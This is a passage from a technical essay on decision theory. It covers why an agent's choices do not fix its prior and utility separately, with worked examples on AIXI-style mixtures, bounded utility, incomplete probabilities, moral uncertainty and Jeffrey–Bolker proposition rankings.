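The mixture $\xi$ already includes whatever Nadia will learn. It gives a good catch on the first trip probability $0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.4=0.8$. After a good first catch, her probability that the sea is rich rises to 0.9, so the probability of a good second catch rises to 0.85. After a poor first catch, the probability of a good second catch falls to 0.6. We can calculate all three catch probabilities from $\xi$ without knowing that she has two hypotheses.

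Nadia's neighbour is certain that catches come in streaks. He believes the first catch will be good with probability 0.8, and the next with probability 0.85 if the first was good and 0.6 if it was poor. If his probabilities for later trips also match hers, he and Nadia have the same $\xi$. With the same utility function, they will value every policy alike, even though she is uncertain about the environment and he isn't. So even an observer who knew $\xi$ exactly couldn't recover her hypotheses or their weights.

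AI theorists use mixtures over very large sets of environments. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), an agent gives each program a prior probability of being a true model of the environment, and summing these priors gives a prior probability for each history. The agent's utility function assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could generate, and acts optimally in the resulting mixture.

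### Changing the environment and the utility function together

Choose any other environment $\mu'$ that gives positive probability to every history to which $\mu$ does. For each history with $\mu'(h)>0$, set

$$U'(h)=\frac{U(h)\,\mu(h)}{\mu'(h)}.$$

Then $\mu'(h)U'(h)=\mu(h)U(h)$ for every history, so every policy has the same value as before. If Nadia thinks the probability of a good catch is 0.8, and values a trip with a good catch at 10 and one with a poor catch at 0, going is worth $0.8\times 10=8$ to her. Someone who thinks the probability is only 0.2, but values a good catch at 40, also gets $0.2\times 40=8$. If staying in port is worth the same to both, they will make the same decision about going to sea.

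This is the trade that Rosa and Dan illustrated, with histories in place of states, but the order of the steps now matters. For Rosa, we could have started by multiplying each state's probability by any positive number. If the results didn't add up to one, we could have divided them all by their total, which would have changed only the unit of utility. If we do the same to an environment, the result may not be an environment.

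Suppose Nadia hears a forecast before she decides whether to go, and she thinks it is equally likely to be "clear" or "fog". Multiply the probability of every history in which she hears "clear" and goes, or hears "fog" and stays, by 1.5. Multiply the probability of the others by 0.5. The forecasts now have these weights:

| | "clear" | "fog" | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia goes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
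| Nadia stays | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each row adds up to one, so nothing looks wrong if Nadia decides before she hears the forecast. But if she goes when it is clear and stays when there is fog, the probabilities of everything that can happen to her add up to $0.75+0.75=1.5$. If she does the opposite, they add up to 0.5. We can't fix this by dividing by the total, because the total depends on her policy.

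The weights fail because they make the forecast depend on what Nadia does after she hears it. Leike and Hutter require environments to be *chronological*, meaning that the probability of an observation can't depend on later actions. In symbols, $\sum_{o_t} \mu(h_{<t}a_to_t) = \mu(h_{<t})$ for every action $a_t$. If we choose a $\mu'$ that satisfies this condition and then calculate $U'$, the problem can't arise, because a utility function may assign any numbers to histories.

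For the same reason, we can't always find beliefs that fit a new utility function. If Nadia goes to sea, at least one of the catches must be worth as much to her as staying in port. An observer can therefore reject any utility function that ranks staying in port above both catches, without knowing what she expects to catch.

### What a single problem leaves open

Nadia's decision doesn't even reveal the products. Her utilities are 10 for a good catch and 0 for a poor one, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so the products are 8 and 0. If she valued both catches at 8, the products would be 6.4 and 1.6. Going would still be worth 8, so the observer learns only the sum of the products for each action.

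| | Probability of a good catch | Utility of good, poor | Products | Value of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 10, 0 | 8, 0 | 8 |
| Different belief | 0.2 | 40, 0 | 8, 0 | 8 |
| Different products | 0.8 | 8, 8 | 6.4, 1.6 | 8 |

The bottom row describes someone who likes going to sea and doesn't care what she catches. Rosa's observer could rule out such a person by offering bets that pay in one kind of weather and not the other. But every action that could give Nadia a good catch could also give her a poor one.

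With several steps, the freedom is larger, but we can still describe it exactly. Let

$$d(h)=\mu'(h)\,U'(h)-\mu(h)\,U(h)$$

be the change in the product for each complete history. Take everything up to the last observation as given, and add up $d$ over the observations that could come next. The total has to be the same for every last action that the agent could have taken. Now assign this common total to the history as it stood before the last action, and repeat the calculation for the action before that. Continue to the beginning, where the single total that remains has to be zero. Two pairs give every policy the same value exactly when their products pass this test.

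The test is necessary. Suppose the totals for going and staying differed after some history, and take two policies that differ only in that one goes and the other stays after that history. The two pairs would disagree about how much better one policy is than the other. The test is also sufficient. If all actions have the same total at every step, it doesn't matter how likely the policy is to choose each one, and its value changes by the total left at the beginning, which is zero. If the pairs only have to rank the policies alike, we may first multiply $\mu(h)U(h)$ by any positive number, and the total left at the beginning may be any constant.

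For example, suppose Nadia gets 4 extra units of utility whenever the forecast is clear and loses 4 whenever it is foggy, whatever she does next. Each forecast has probability one half, so the products for clear mornings rise by 2 in total and those for foggy mornings fall by 2. Each change is the same whether she goes or stays, and the two cancel at the beginning. A love of clear mornings for their own sake therefore doesn't show in her choices, just as Rosa's feelings about rain don't show in hers.

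We can also count how much a ranking of policies leaves out. Suppose there are two actions and two possible observations on each of ten days. There are $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ complete histories, each with its own product. The values of all policies depend on only 349,526 numbers, one for each of the 349,525 points at which the agent might have to choose, plus one for the overall level. That is about a third of the numbers needed to determine all the products. With a hundred possible observations a day instead of two, the share falls to about one in two hundred, because the agent still has only two actions to show its preferences with.

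When the observer knows the environment, replacing utilities of 10 and 0 with 8 and 8 is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, which shifts reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. Any change to the reward for an impossible move also counts, because that reward doesn't affect the average. Skalse and Abate point out that some earlier analyses, including Ng and Russell's, could not capture this freedom because their rewards never depended on where an action led. Nadia's observer doesn't know the environment either, so the observer can vary the beliefs attributed to her as well as redistribute her utility.

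### Histories that never end

If Nadia never stops fishing, a complete history is an infinite sequence. Usually each infinite sequence has probability zero, so we can't calculate $\mu(h)/\mu'(h)$ for a single sequence. There may still be a *density ratio*, a function on infinite sequences by which we can weight $\mu'$ to get $\mu$. But two environments can have the same possible finite histories and still have no density ratio.

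Suppose that at each step an agent can press a lever for a reward of 1, and then sees the result of a coin toss that doesn't depend on the lever. The agent believes the coin is fair and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. We want to redescribe it as an agent that believes the coin lands heads with probability 0.6.

The formula for $U'$ works for any fixed number of tosses, but not for infinite sequences. By the law of large numbers, with probability one, the share of heads in an infinite sequence is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.6 for the other, so the sequences that one coin produces with probability one have probability zero under the other. The ratio would have to be zero for almost every sequence that the new agent expects, so its utility would be zero whatever it did.

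We can get around this by translating the rewards one at a time. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and $h_t$ the history up to and including that step. Set

$$r'_t=r_t\,\frac{\mu(h_t)}{\mu'(h_t)}.$$

Only finite histories appear in this ratio. The expected reward at each step is the same as before under every policy, so the expected discounted total is too. The new agent expects more heads than the old one, but it gets a larger reward for pressing the lever after many tails.

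However, the new rewards have no upper limit. Each time the coin lands tails, the ratio grows by a factor of $0.5/0.4=1.25$. If the agent keeps pressing and every toss is tails, its reward at step $t$ is $1.25^t$, and after discounting this is

$$(0.9\times 1.25)^t=1.125^t.$$

Discounting is too weak to keep the total finite along this sequence. An agent that believes in the 0.6 coin assigns probability zero to such sequences, so its expected utility is still finite, but its utility function is unbounded.

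A cleverer translation can't avoid this, even if it shifts utility freely between observations. Suppose one policy never presses, and another presses exactly once, at step $t+1$, and only if the first $t$ tosses were all tails. The original agent values the difference between them at $0.9^{t+1}\times 0.5^t$. An agent that believes in the 0.6 coin gives those $t$ tails probability $0.4^t$, so if its utilities lie between 0 and 1, it can value the difference at no more than $0.4^t$. The original difference divided by this limit is $0.9\times 1.125^t$, which grows without bound, so no choice of unit can make the two agents agree about all such policies.

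If utility must be bounded, an observer who has the full ranking of policies can therefore learn something about the agent's beliefs. For this agent, the observer can rule out every coin whose chance of heads is below 0.45 or above 0.55. Any chance strictly between these limits remains possible, because the discounted rewards then shrink fast enough for their total to be bounded. The limits are closer together for a more patient agent. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are 0.495 and 0.505.

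But this only restricts how beliefs can diverge in the long run. An agent with bounded utility could think that the first ten tosses will each land heads with probability 0.99 and that the coin is fair afterwards. The ratio then has a maximum of about $10^{17}$. The agent's prior could also give probability one half to the coin being fair and one half to its landing heads 60% of the time. This mixture gives every history at least half the probability that the fair coin does, so the ratio never exceeds 2. The density ratio on infinite sequences now exists, and it is 2 when the share of heads is one half and 0 when it is 0.6. The new agent therefore thinks the coin may be biased, but only cares what happens if it is fair. Nobody could tell its policies from those of an agent certain that the coin is fair.

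Whether we should require bounded utility depends partly on how wide the agent's prior is. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives every computable environment a positive probability, and assumes that a program can compute lower bounds on these probabilities. He also assumes that the agent's utility is unbounded and that a program can find observations that guarantee utility above any given level. For each level, some environment produces those observations. De Blanc shows that the utilities in some sequence of these environments grow faster than the environments' probabilities shrink. Infinitely many of these environments each contribute at least 1 to the expected utility of any policy, so the sum is infinite or has no definite value.

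An agent with such a wide prior can therefore compare its options only if its utility is bounded, at least among utility functions that programs can work with in this way. De Blanc's utility function depends only on what the agent perceives. He calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, since it is like assuming people care about their perceptions of their families and not the families themselves.

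Requiring bounded utility does little to narrow down priors as wide as these. Leike and Hutter show that if a program can approximate the weights in a universal mixture from below, the mixture is one of the environments it covers. Any two such mixtures therefore include each other with some positive weight. If the first gives the second a weight of $w$, it gives every history at least $w$ times the probability that the second does, and the same holds in reverse with some other weight. The ratio of their probabilities is therefore bounded, so bounded, discounted rewards stay bounded when we translate them from one mixture to the other. Bounded utility thus can't settle the choice between these priors, which matters because some of them make almost any policy optimal.

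### When the probabilities don't add up

Some of the environments in AIXI's mixture come from programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities they give to the possible next observations add up to less than one. Ideally we would leave these programs out, but no algorithm can identify all of them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the missing probability means when the agent has an arbitrary utility function over histories instead of a stream of rewards.

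The missing probability can be interpreted as the probability that the history ends at that point, perhaps because the agent dies. The utility function then has to assign values to finite histories as well as infinite ones. Alternatively, the agent may not know what comes next and be unable to assign probabilities to it. Its beliefs are then a set of probability measures, which distribute the missing probability over the possible continuations in every way they can. To choose between policies, Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that judges each policy by the measure in the set that gives it the lowest expected utility. They calculate this value with the *Choquet integral*, a form of expected value for probabilities that aren't additive.

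In one example, an agent can take a safe action for a reward of 1 or a risky one for a reward of 2. Each risky action has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step $t$ are weighted by $2^{-t}$.

| | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Missing probability means death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Missing probability means ignorance, and the agent assumes the worst | 1 | 4/3 |

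If the agent thinks it might die, it prefers the safe action. If it is only ignorant, the worst outcome it considers is a reward of 1 at every later step, because the example allows no lower reward. It has nothing to lose from the risky action, so it prefers that one. The two agents have the same incomplete probabilities and value every infinite history alike, yet they rank these policies in opposite ways.

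We can treat "the end" as one more observation, which repeats forever once it has occurred. The probabilities then add up to one, and everything above applies, so behaviour depends on the probability of the end multiplied by its utility. A one in ten chance of an end with utility −100 contributes as much to expected utility as a one in a hundred chance of an end with utility −1,000. If we also adjust the utilities of carrying on to offset the change in its probability, an agent that considers death likely and moderately bad will act like one that considers it unlikely and terrible, so an observer who sees the agent play safe can't tell which of the two it is.

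Wyeth and Hutter prove that, when utilities aren't negative, the pessimist's calculation gives the same result as treating the missing probability as the probability of death and valuing death exactly as much as the worst possible continuation. So an observer can't tell whether the agent is ignorant and pessimistic or thinks it might die and values death this way. But not every agent that thinks it might die is equivalent to a pessimist, because it can value death more or less than the worst continuation.

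Wyeth and Hutter don't think either interpretation is clearly right. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they accept that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

They also show that some agents have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ yields $1-1/t$ with no discounting. The agent should press eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step. Inferring what an agent wants by assuming that it follows its best policy therefore requires assuming that a best policy exists.

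To guarantee this, Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be *continuous*, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. This requirement doesn't identify the agent's beliefs about the coin either. The agent that only cared what happened if the coin was fair had a utility function that wasn't continuous, because it depended on the share of heads in an infinite sequence, which no finite number of tosses can settle. But if we translate its rewards one at a time, no reward is more than doubled and discounting still makes the distant future negligible. The resulting utility function is continuous and gives every policy the same value as before.

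### Uncertainty about what one wants

The agents considered so far are uncertain only about the world. People are also uncertain about what is worth wanting, and this second uncertainty gives two different minds another way to produce the same behaviour.

Another Alice and Bob each want to donate to either a clinic or a campaign for better conditions on farms. Alice is uncertain whether animal welfare matters, and gives probability 0.3 to the view that it does. Bob has no such uncertainty. He values a weighted sum of the two views, with weights that happen to equal Alice's probabilities.

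| | If only people matter | If animals matter too | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Farm campaign | 0 | 20 | 6 |

Both give to the clinic. As long as Alice learns nothing new about ethics, she and Bob will make the same choice in every case, because both maximise $0.7U_1+0.3U_2$, where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the utility functions in the first two columns. But suppose a friend who wants to help them discovers that animals do matter. The friend should support the farm campaign for Alice, since that is what she would want if she knew, but should still support the clinic for Bob because his values haven't changed.

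One reply is that Alice would try to find out the answer, by reading philosophy or asking someone who might know, and Bob wouldn't bother. Suppose an expert could tell her the answer for certain. She would give to the clinic if only people matter and to the farm campaign if animals do too, so the expected value of asking is $0.7\times 10+0.3\times 20=13$, compared with 10 if she doesn't ask. If the good she does is proportional to the money she gives, she would spend up to $3/13$ of her money, or about 23%, on the expert's fee, while Bob would spend nothing.

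The thought experiment excludes this possibility by assuming that Alice cannot find out more. Its critics doubt that this matters in practice. An observer could wait until she learned something about ethics, or arrange for her to do so. A clever enough observer might not need to, because almost anything a person does, even how she eats breakfast, reveals a little about how her brain works and so about how she would respond to a moral argument. But inferring Alice's response from how her brain works goes beyond treating her as an agent with beliefs and utilities, and it requires assumptions about how brains and values are related.

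The computer science literature has agents that, like Alice, have a reason to look for evidence about their own goals. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and treats the rewards it receives as evidence about which is correct. An agent learning chess, for instance, may not know at first which positions are valuable.

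Seeking information does distinguish Alice from Bob. But it doesn't distinguish her from everyone who is certain of their values, because a utility function over histories can depend on what the agent has heard. Let $c_i$ be the probability Alice gives to utility function $U_i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the environment she expects if $U_i$ is correct. In this example, the environments differ in what the expert will say. The value of a policy to her is

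$$\sum_i c_i\sum_h \pi(h)\,\mu_i(h)\,U_i(h)=\sum_h \pi(h)\,\xi(h)\,\bar U(h),$$

where $\xi(h)=\sum_i c_i\mu_i(h)$ and

$$\bar U(h)=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,\mu_i(h)\,U_i(h)}{\xi(h)}.$$

This is the same step that combined Nadia's two hypotheses about the sea into one mixture. For each history, $\bar U$ is the average of the utility functions, weighted by the probability Alice would assign to each after that history.

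Another agent, Clara, believes $\xi$ and is certain that her utility function is $\bar U$. Giving to the farm campaign is worth 6 to her if she hasn't consulted the expert, 20 if the expert has told her that animals matter, and 0 if the expert has told her that they don't. She will pay the same fee as Alice and follow the same advice. She won't bribe the expert to say that animals matter, because the bribe would be part of the history, and Alice wouldn't believe an expert she had bribed. Alice's choices in this environment, including whether to find out more, can't distinguish her from Clara.

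Even an observer who knows that Alice is uncertain can't tell from her choices how uncertain she is. Suppose we raise her probability that animals matter from 0.3 to 0.6 and halve all the utilities in that column. We also lower her probability for the other view from 0.7 to 0.4 and multiply its utilities by 1.75. The clinic is still worth 10 to her, the farm campaign 6 and asking the expert 13, so she will give the same money to the same causes and pay the same fee.

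Clara's values are strange, and most people would reject them at once in favour of Alice's. This requires assuming that what an expert says has no effect on how much good a donation does, but nothing in Alice's choices supports that assumption. The difference between their values affects what the friend who knows that animals matter should do with their money. Alice and Clara will both choose the farm campaign if the friend can tell them that animals matter. But if the friend has to give the money away without speaking to them, Alice's share should go to the farms and Clara's to the clinic.

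## When preferences are over propositions, even the product is not fixed

Rosa ranked bets and Nadia ranked policies, both by adding up products of probability and utility. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (in *The Logic of Decision*) and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which the agent ranks propositions instead. The value of a proposition is a sum of these products divided by its probability. Because of this division, the ranking no longer fixes the product, but it leaves far less freedom in the prior than Rosa's bets did.

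### Ranking propositions

A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Each world is a complete state, including what the agent does and what happens to it as a result. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example "I have a refreshing swim with friends". This proposition is true in some worlds where the swimmer gets cramp and in others where they don't.

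The value of a proposition $A$ is the agent's expected utility given that $A$ is true:

$$V(A)=\frac{\sum_{w\in A}P(w)\,u(w)}{P(A)}.$$

If a swim with cramp is worth −10, one without cramp is worth 5, and a swimmer has a one in ten chance of cramp, the swim is worth $0.1\times(-10)+0.9\times 5=3.5$. Acts are propositions too, so deciding to swim means making "I swim" true, and the agent gives this proposition a probability like any other. The agent also ranks propositions that nobody can make true, such as "it will rain tomorrow", by how welcome the news would be.

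Let $Q(A)$ denote the sum in the numerator, so $Q(A)=P(A)V(A)$, the product of probability and value. Both $P$ and $Q$ add up when we use "or" to join propositions that can't be true together, and the ranking depends only on the ratio $Q/P$.

Unlike Savage's agent, Jeffrey's never has to rank impossible acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's agent only joins propositions with "or" and negates them, so each proposition keeps the probability that the agent actually gives it.

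The two most important of Bolker's axioms are *averaging* and *impartiality*. Averaging requires "A or B" to lie between A and B in the ranking when the two can't both be true. Impartiality concerns comparisons that reveal which of two equally ranked propositions is more likely. Suppose A and B are both worth 10, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and C is worth 0 and has probability 0.2. Then "A or C" is worth 6.7 and "B or C" only 5, because A is more likely than B and so has more weight in the average. Impartiality requires us to reach the same conclusion about which of A and B is more likely whichever C we use.

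Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we can explain the impartiality axiom only by assuming the formula it is supposed to justify, though he thinks one of Savage's axioms has the same fault. In *The Logic of Decision*, his notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) calls impartiality a thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles, and compares it to Euclid's parallel postulate.

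### Which changes preserve the ranking

Take four constants and mix the two measures:

$$P'=cQ+dP,\qquad Q'=aQ+bP.$$

Since $Q=PV$, this is the same as

$$P'=P\,(cV+d),\qquad V'=\frac{aV+b}{cV+d}.$$

For $P'$ to be a probability measure, $cV+d$ has to be positive for every proposition and equal to 1 for the sure proposition, the one that is true in every world. For the ranking to survive, a better proposition must still have a higher value. If two propositions had values $x$ and $y$, the difference between their new values is

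$$\frac{ax+b}{cx+d}-\frac{ay+b}{cy+d}=\frac{(ad-bc)(x-y)}{(cx+d)(cy+d)}.$$

The denominator is positive, so the order stays the same exactly when $ad-bc>0$.

Bolker proved that no other changes work, provided that every proposition can be divided into smaller ones. To see why, pick a level $x$ between the best and worst values and let $m=Q-xP$, which is positive for propositions better than $x$, negative for worse ones and zero for those at $x$. A second pair that fits the ranking must give all propositions at $x$ the same value $x'$, so $m'=Q'-x'P'$ is zero whenever $m$ is. Now take a proposition better than $x$ and one worse than $x$. Cut a piece from each so that the pieces don't overlap, each piece is the same fraction of its proposition under both pairs, and $m$ sums to zero over the two pieces. Then $m'$ must also sum to zero, so the ratio $m'/m$ is the same for both propositions, and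 therefore for every proposition not at $x$. Repeating this at a second level gives two linear equations, and solving them expresses $P'$ and $Q'$ as linear combinations of $P$ and $Q$.

Samet and Schmeidler (2022) report in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* that the logician Kurt Gödel suggested this linear structure to Jeffrey.

Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, worth 1, 2 and 3, and let $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=0.25$ and $d=0.5$. The sure proposition is worth 2, so $cV+d$ equals 1 for it, and $ad-bc=0.5$. The worlds' probabilities become 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12, and their values become 4/3, 2 and 12/5.

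| True in worlds | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1.33 |
| 1 or 2 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 7/12 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 3 | 2/3 | 2.5 | 3/4 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 5/12 | 2.4 |

All seven propositions keep their places, including the three that tie. The new agent thinks the best world is more likely than the old one did, but it sees less difference between the best world and the middle one. (With only three indivisible worlds, some other priors would fit as well, because seven propositions allow few comparisons. The change in the table is of the kind that survives however finely we divide the worlds.)

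### One free number instead of many

Only one of the four constants really concerns the prior. Two of them set the zero and unit of utility, and the condition on the sure proposition removes another. Broome uses this to simplify the formulas by giving the sure proposition the value 0 in both pairs. Then $b=0$ and $d=1$, so

$$P'=P\,(1+cV),\qquad V'=\frac{aV}{1+cV}.$$

On this scale our three worlds are worth −1, 0 and 1. Their new probabilities are $(1-c)/3$, $1/3$ and $(1+c)/3$, for any $c$ between −1 and 1, so the best world can have any probability between 0 and 2/3. But the middle world keeps its probability of 1/3, as does any other proposition that started with probability 1/3 and is exactly as good as the sure proposition.

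With a thousand states, bets like Rosa's would leave 999 numbers in the prior undetermined, while a ranking of propositions leaves only one undetermined, even though the utility of a world can depend on anything in it, including the weather.

In Jeffrey's theory, a preference ranking can distinguish Rosa from Dan, though no bet on the weather could, because the ranking includes comparisons that bets don't. Rosa compares "it rains and I win a dollar" with "it stays dry and I win a dollar". If having no extra money is worth 0 to her in either weather, she values the first at 3 and the second at 1, while Dan values them equally.

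But it isn't obvious that anyone could observe this ranking, since nobody can offer Rosa a choice between rain and dry weather. Samet and Schmeidler suggest two readings: one event is more desirable than another if the agent would be more pleased to learn of it, or if the agent would choose it given the power to do so. They accept that we would need to rely on people's reports, which are often unreliable, and hope that brain recordings and online activity will help. They also point out that many of Savage's comparisons are just as hypothetical.

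Even choices between available acts may not follow the ranking. Broome describes two self-interested twins who think alike and must each act nicely or nastily. Acting nicely earns 5 if the other twin is nice and 0 if she is nasty, while acting nastily earns 7 or 1 in the same two cases. If each twin thinks there's a 90% chance the other will do the same as her, acting nicely is worth $0.9\times 5=4.5$ and acting nastily $0.1\times 7+0.9\times 1=1.6$. Jeffrey's formula therefore ranks niceness first, although each twin earns more by being nasty, whatever the other does.

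Broome says most people think a self-interested twin should be nasty, since her act has no influence on her sister's. He keeps the theory as an account of what would be good news, rather than of what to do. This is a serious limitation for an observer, because a nasty twin may still think her own niceness would be better news. Reading her act as her ranking of the two propositions would then give the wrong answer.

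### Why unbounded utility fixes the prior

If the values of propositions have neither an upper nor a lower limit, $c$ must be 0. A positive $c$ would make $1+cV$ negative for a sufficiently bad proposition, and a negative $c$ would do the same for a sufficiently good one. With $c=0$, $P'=P$, and only the zero and unit of utility can change.

The freedom returns if values are bounded on even one side. Suppose values start at 0 and have no upper bound, and the sure proposition has value 1. With $a=1$, $b=0$ and $c=d=0.5$, the new value is $2V/(V+1)$, which never reaches 2. The same preferences therefore have both a bounded and an unbounded representation. Broome concludes that unbounded values needn't mean that anything is extremely desirable.

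A theory like Savage's can't use this route to a unique prior. If utilities are unbounded and the agent must rank every conceivable gamble, we can construct a gamble with infinite expected utility by assigning suitable probabilities to better and better outcomes. Jeffrey's agent never faces such a gamble, because it can't assign new probabilities to propositions.

It is hard to tell whether someone's preferences are unbounded in both directions, though. Such preferences have no best or worst proposition, but Broome notes that some preferences with neither still allow bounded utilities. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for unboundedness, which Broome finds too opaque to interpret. An observer who merely assumed unbounded utility would be choosing the prior instead of inferring it from behaviour.

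### Two measures in a plane

Vladimir Nesov found the same freedom by writing the theory with two probability measures. With finitely many worlds, we can shift utilities until they are all positive and scale them until $Q$ sums to 1, which gives $Q$ the mathematical form of a probability. When the agent learns something, we can update both measures by Bayes' rule, and their ratio still ranks the propositions correctly. Nesov calls $Q$ "shouldness" and argues that choosing a prior is part of specifying what an agent prefers.

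He describes the permitted mixtures with two parameters:

$$p'=\alpha p+(1-\beta)q,\qquad q'=\beta q+(1-\alpha)p,$$

where every $p'$ and $q'$ has to remain positive. He gives the further condition as $\alpha>\beta$, but this is a slip. Here $a=\beta$, $b=1-\alpha$, $c=1-\beta$ and $d=\alpha$, so

$$ad-bc=\alpha\beta-(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)=\alpha+\beta-1.$$

The worlds keep their order exactly when $\alpha+\beta>1$. For instance, if we scale our three worlds to be worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5, then $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.3$ satisfy Nesov's condition but reverse the order, making the worst world worth 1 and the best 0.72. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.8$, which violate his condition, the order is preserved, and the worst world is worth 1.14 and the best 1.78.

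Abram Demski, developing an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, draws each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with horizontal coordinate $P$ and vertical coordinate $Q$. If two propositions are incompatible, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows. The value of a proposition is the slope of its arrow, so the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have greater slope. We can stretch, shear or rotate the picture without changing this order, as long as we don't reflect it and every arrow stays to the right of the vertical axis. If utility is unbounded in both directions, some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down, so any rotation moves one of them across the axis and gives it a negative probability.

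In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right and doesn't know which of two equally likely worlds is real. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. Rotating the arrows by 30° and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the following numbers.

| | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
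|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, goes left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, goes right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, goes left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, goes right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Going left is still better. It was worth 0.25 against −0.25 for going right, and is now worth 0.97 against 0.29.

Even the product isn't fixed. Before the rotation, the traveller's choice of path made a difference of 2 in Left World and 1 in Right World. Since the worlds were equally likely, the product of probability and this difference was twice as large in Left World. A full ranking of Savage's acts would have fixed that ratio at 2. After the rotation, the worlds are still equally likely, but the differences are 4 and 1.45, so the ratio is 2.75.

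The rotation also makes the traveller's choice of path evidence about which world is real. Before the rotation, the traveller believed the two were independent. Afterwards, their probability for Left World is 0.25 if they learn that they will go left and 0.69 if they learn that they will go right. One critic asked how such a correlation could arise and whether the picture made sense for decisions at all. Demski agreed that the correlation was peculiar, but replied that it follows from the axioms and that theories like Savage's avoid it only by ruling it out from the start.

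Another critic pointed out that we may know more about the agent. If the traveller regards the path as independent of the world, the probabilities have to reflect that. This removes all the freedom in the example. Multiplying each old probability by $1+cV$, independence requires

$$(1+c)(1+0.5c)=(1-c)(1-0.5c),$$

and the only solution is $c=0$. But the ranking alone can't tell us that the traveller regards them as independent.

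The ranking restricts the denominator more than a more sceptical reader recognised. This reader saw no reason to call the denominator a probability, and thought that if we write any preference as a ratio, we shouldn't be surprised that we can shift things from one part to the other. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers "B or C" to "A or C". No utility function produces this ranking if the three are equally likely. But the ranking follows if A has probability 0.1 and is worth 3, B has 0.6 and is worth 2, and C has 0.3 and is worth 1, since "B or C" is then worth 1.67 and "A or C" only 1.5. The sceptic is right, however, that nothing in the ranking shows that the denominator is what the agent believes.

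### What would single out one prior

Because only one number, $c$, is free, a little extra information can be enough to fix it. If the agent judges two propositions equally likely but doesn't value them equally, then $c$ must be 0 for any other pair of probability and utility functions that respects this judgement. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* adds a full ranking of propositions by likelihood to the preference data, and obtains a unique probability function and a utility that is unique up to its zero and unit. This abandons the attempt to derive belief from preference alone, which the author thinks was misguided. *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* uses only preferences, but has the agent rank conditionals, such as "if it rains, I will win", as well as ordinary propositions. This also yields a unique probability function.

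Samet and Schmeidler instead put Savage's consequences back into Jeffrey's theory. In their example, Eve has submitted a paper to a journal, which may reject it, ask for revisions or accept it. Once her act is fixed, each state determines one of these consequences, so she can rank events by expected utility. They assume as an axiom that only the consequences matter to her, so "accepted, with Alice as editor" is exactly as good as "accepted".

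This makes some of her probabilities unique. All the states in which the journal accepts the paper have the same value, so any permitted change multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. An observer can therefore learn how likely she thinks Alice is to be the editor if the paper is accepted, but not exactly how likely she thinks acceptance is.

| | Rejected | Revisions | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
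| Probability, first pair | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Utility, first pair | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Probability, second pair | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Utility, second pair | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

Both pairs give the same ranking of events. Samet and Schmeidler call the second Eve more optimistic because she gives better consequences relatively more probability. They also call her more content because a request for revisions already gives her most of what she wants. They prove that the possible probabilities of the consequences always form a line from less to more optimistic, and that contentment rises along it. If rejection and acceptance were the only consequences, the observer could learn nothing about Eve's probability of acceptance, since any value between 0 and 1 would fit.

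In an earlier draft of the paper, Samet and Schmeidler (2018) show how to reach Savage's unique pair. They give Eve a separate ranking of events for each act and require two kinds of agreement between these rankings. How she compares two events can't depend on what the act yields outside them. And if two events are equally desirable under each of two acts, the rankings for those acts must agree about which event is more likely.

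Suppose one journal would accept Eve's paper if a certain referee were free and reject it if she were busy. Another journal would accept it in some states where the referee is free and some where she is busy. For the second journal, those states all have the same value, so Eve's ranking reveals their relative probabilities. Because the rankings agree, the observer can use those probabilities for the first journal too. By comparing enough acts this way, the observer can work out the probability of every event, and then the utilities.

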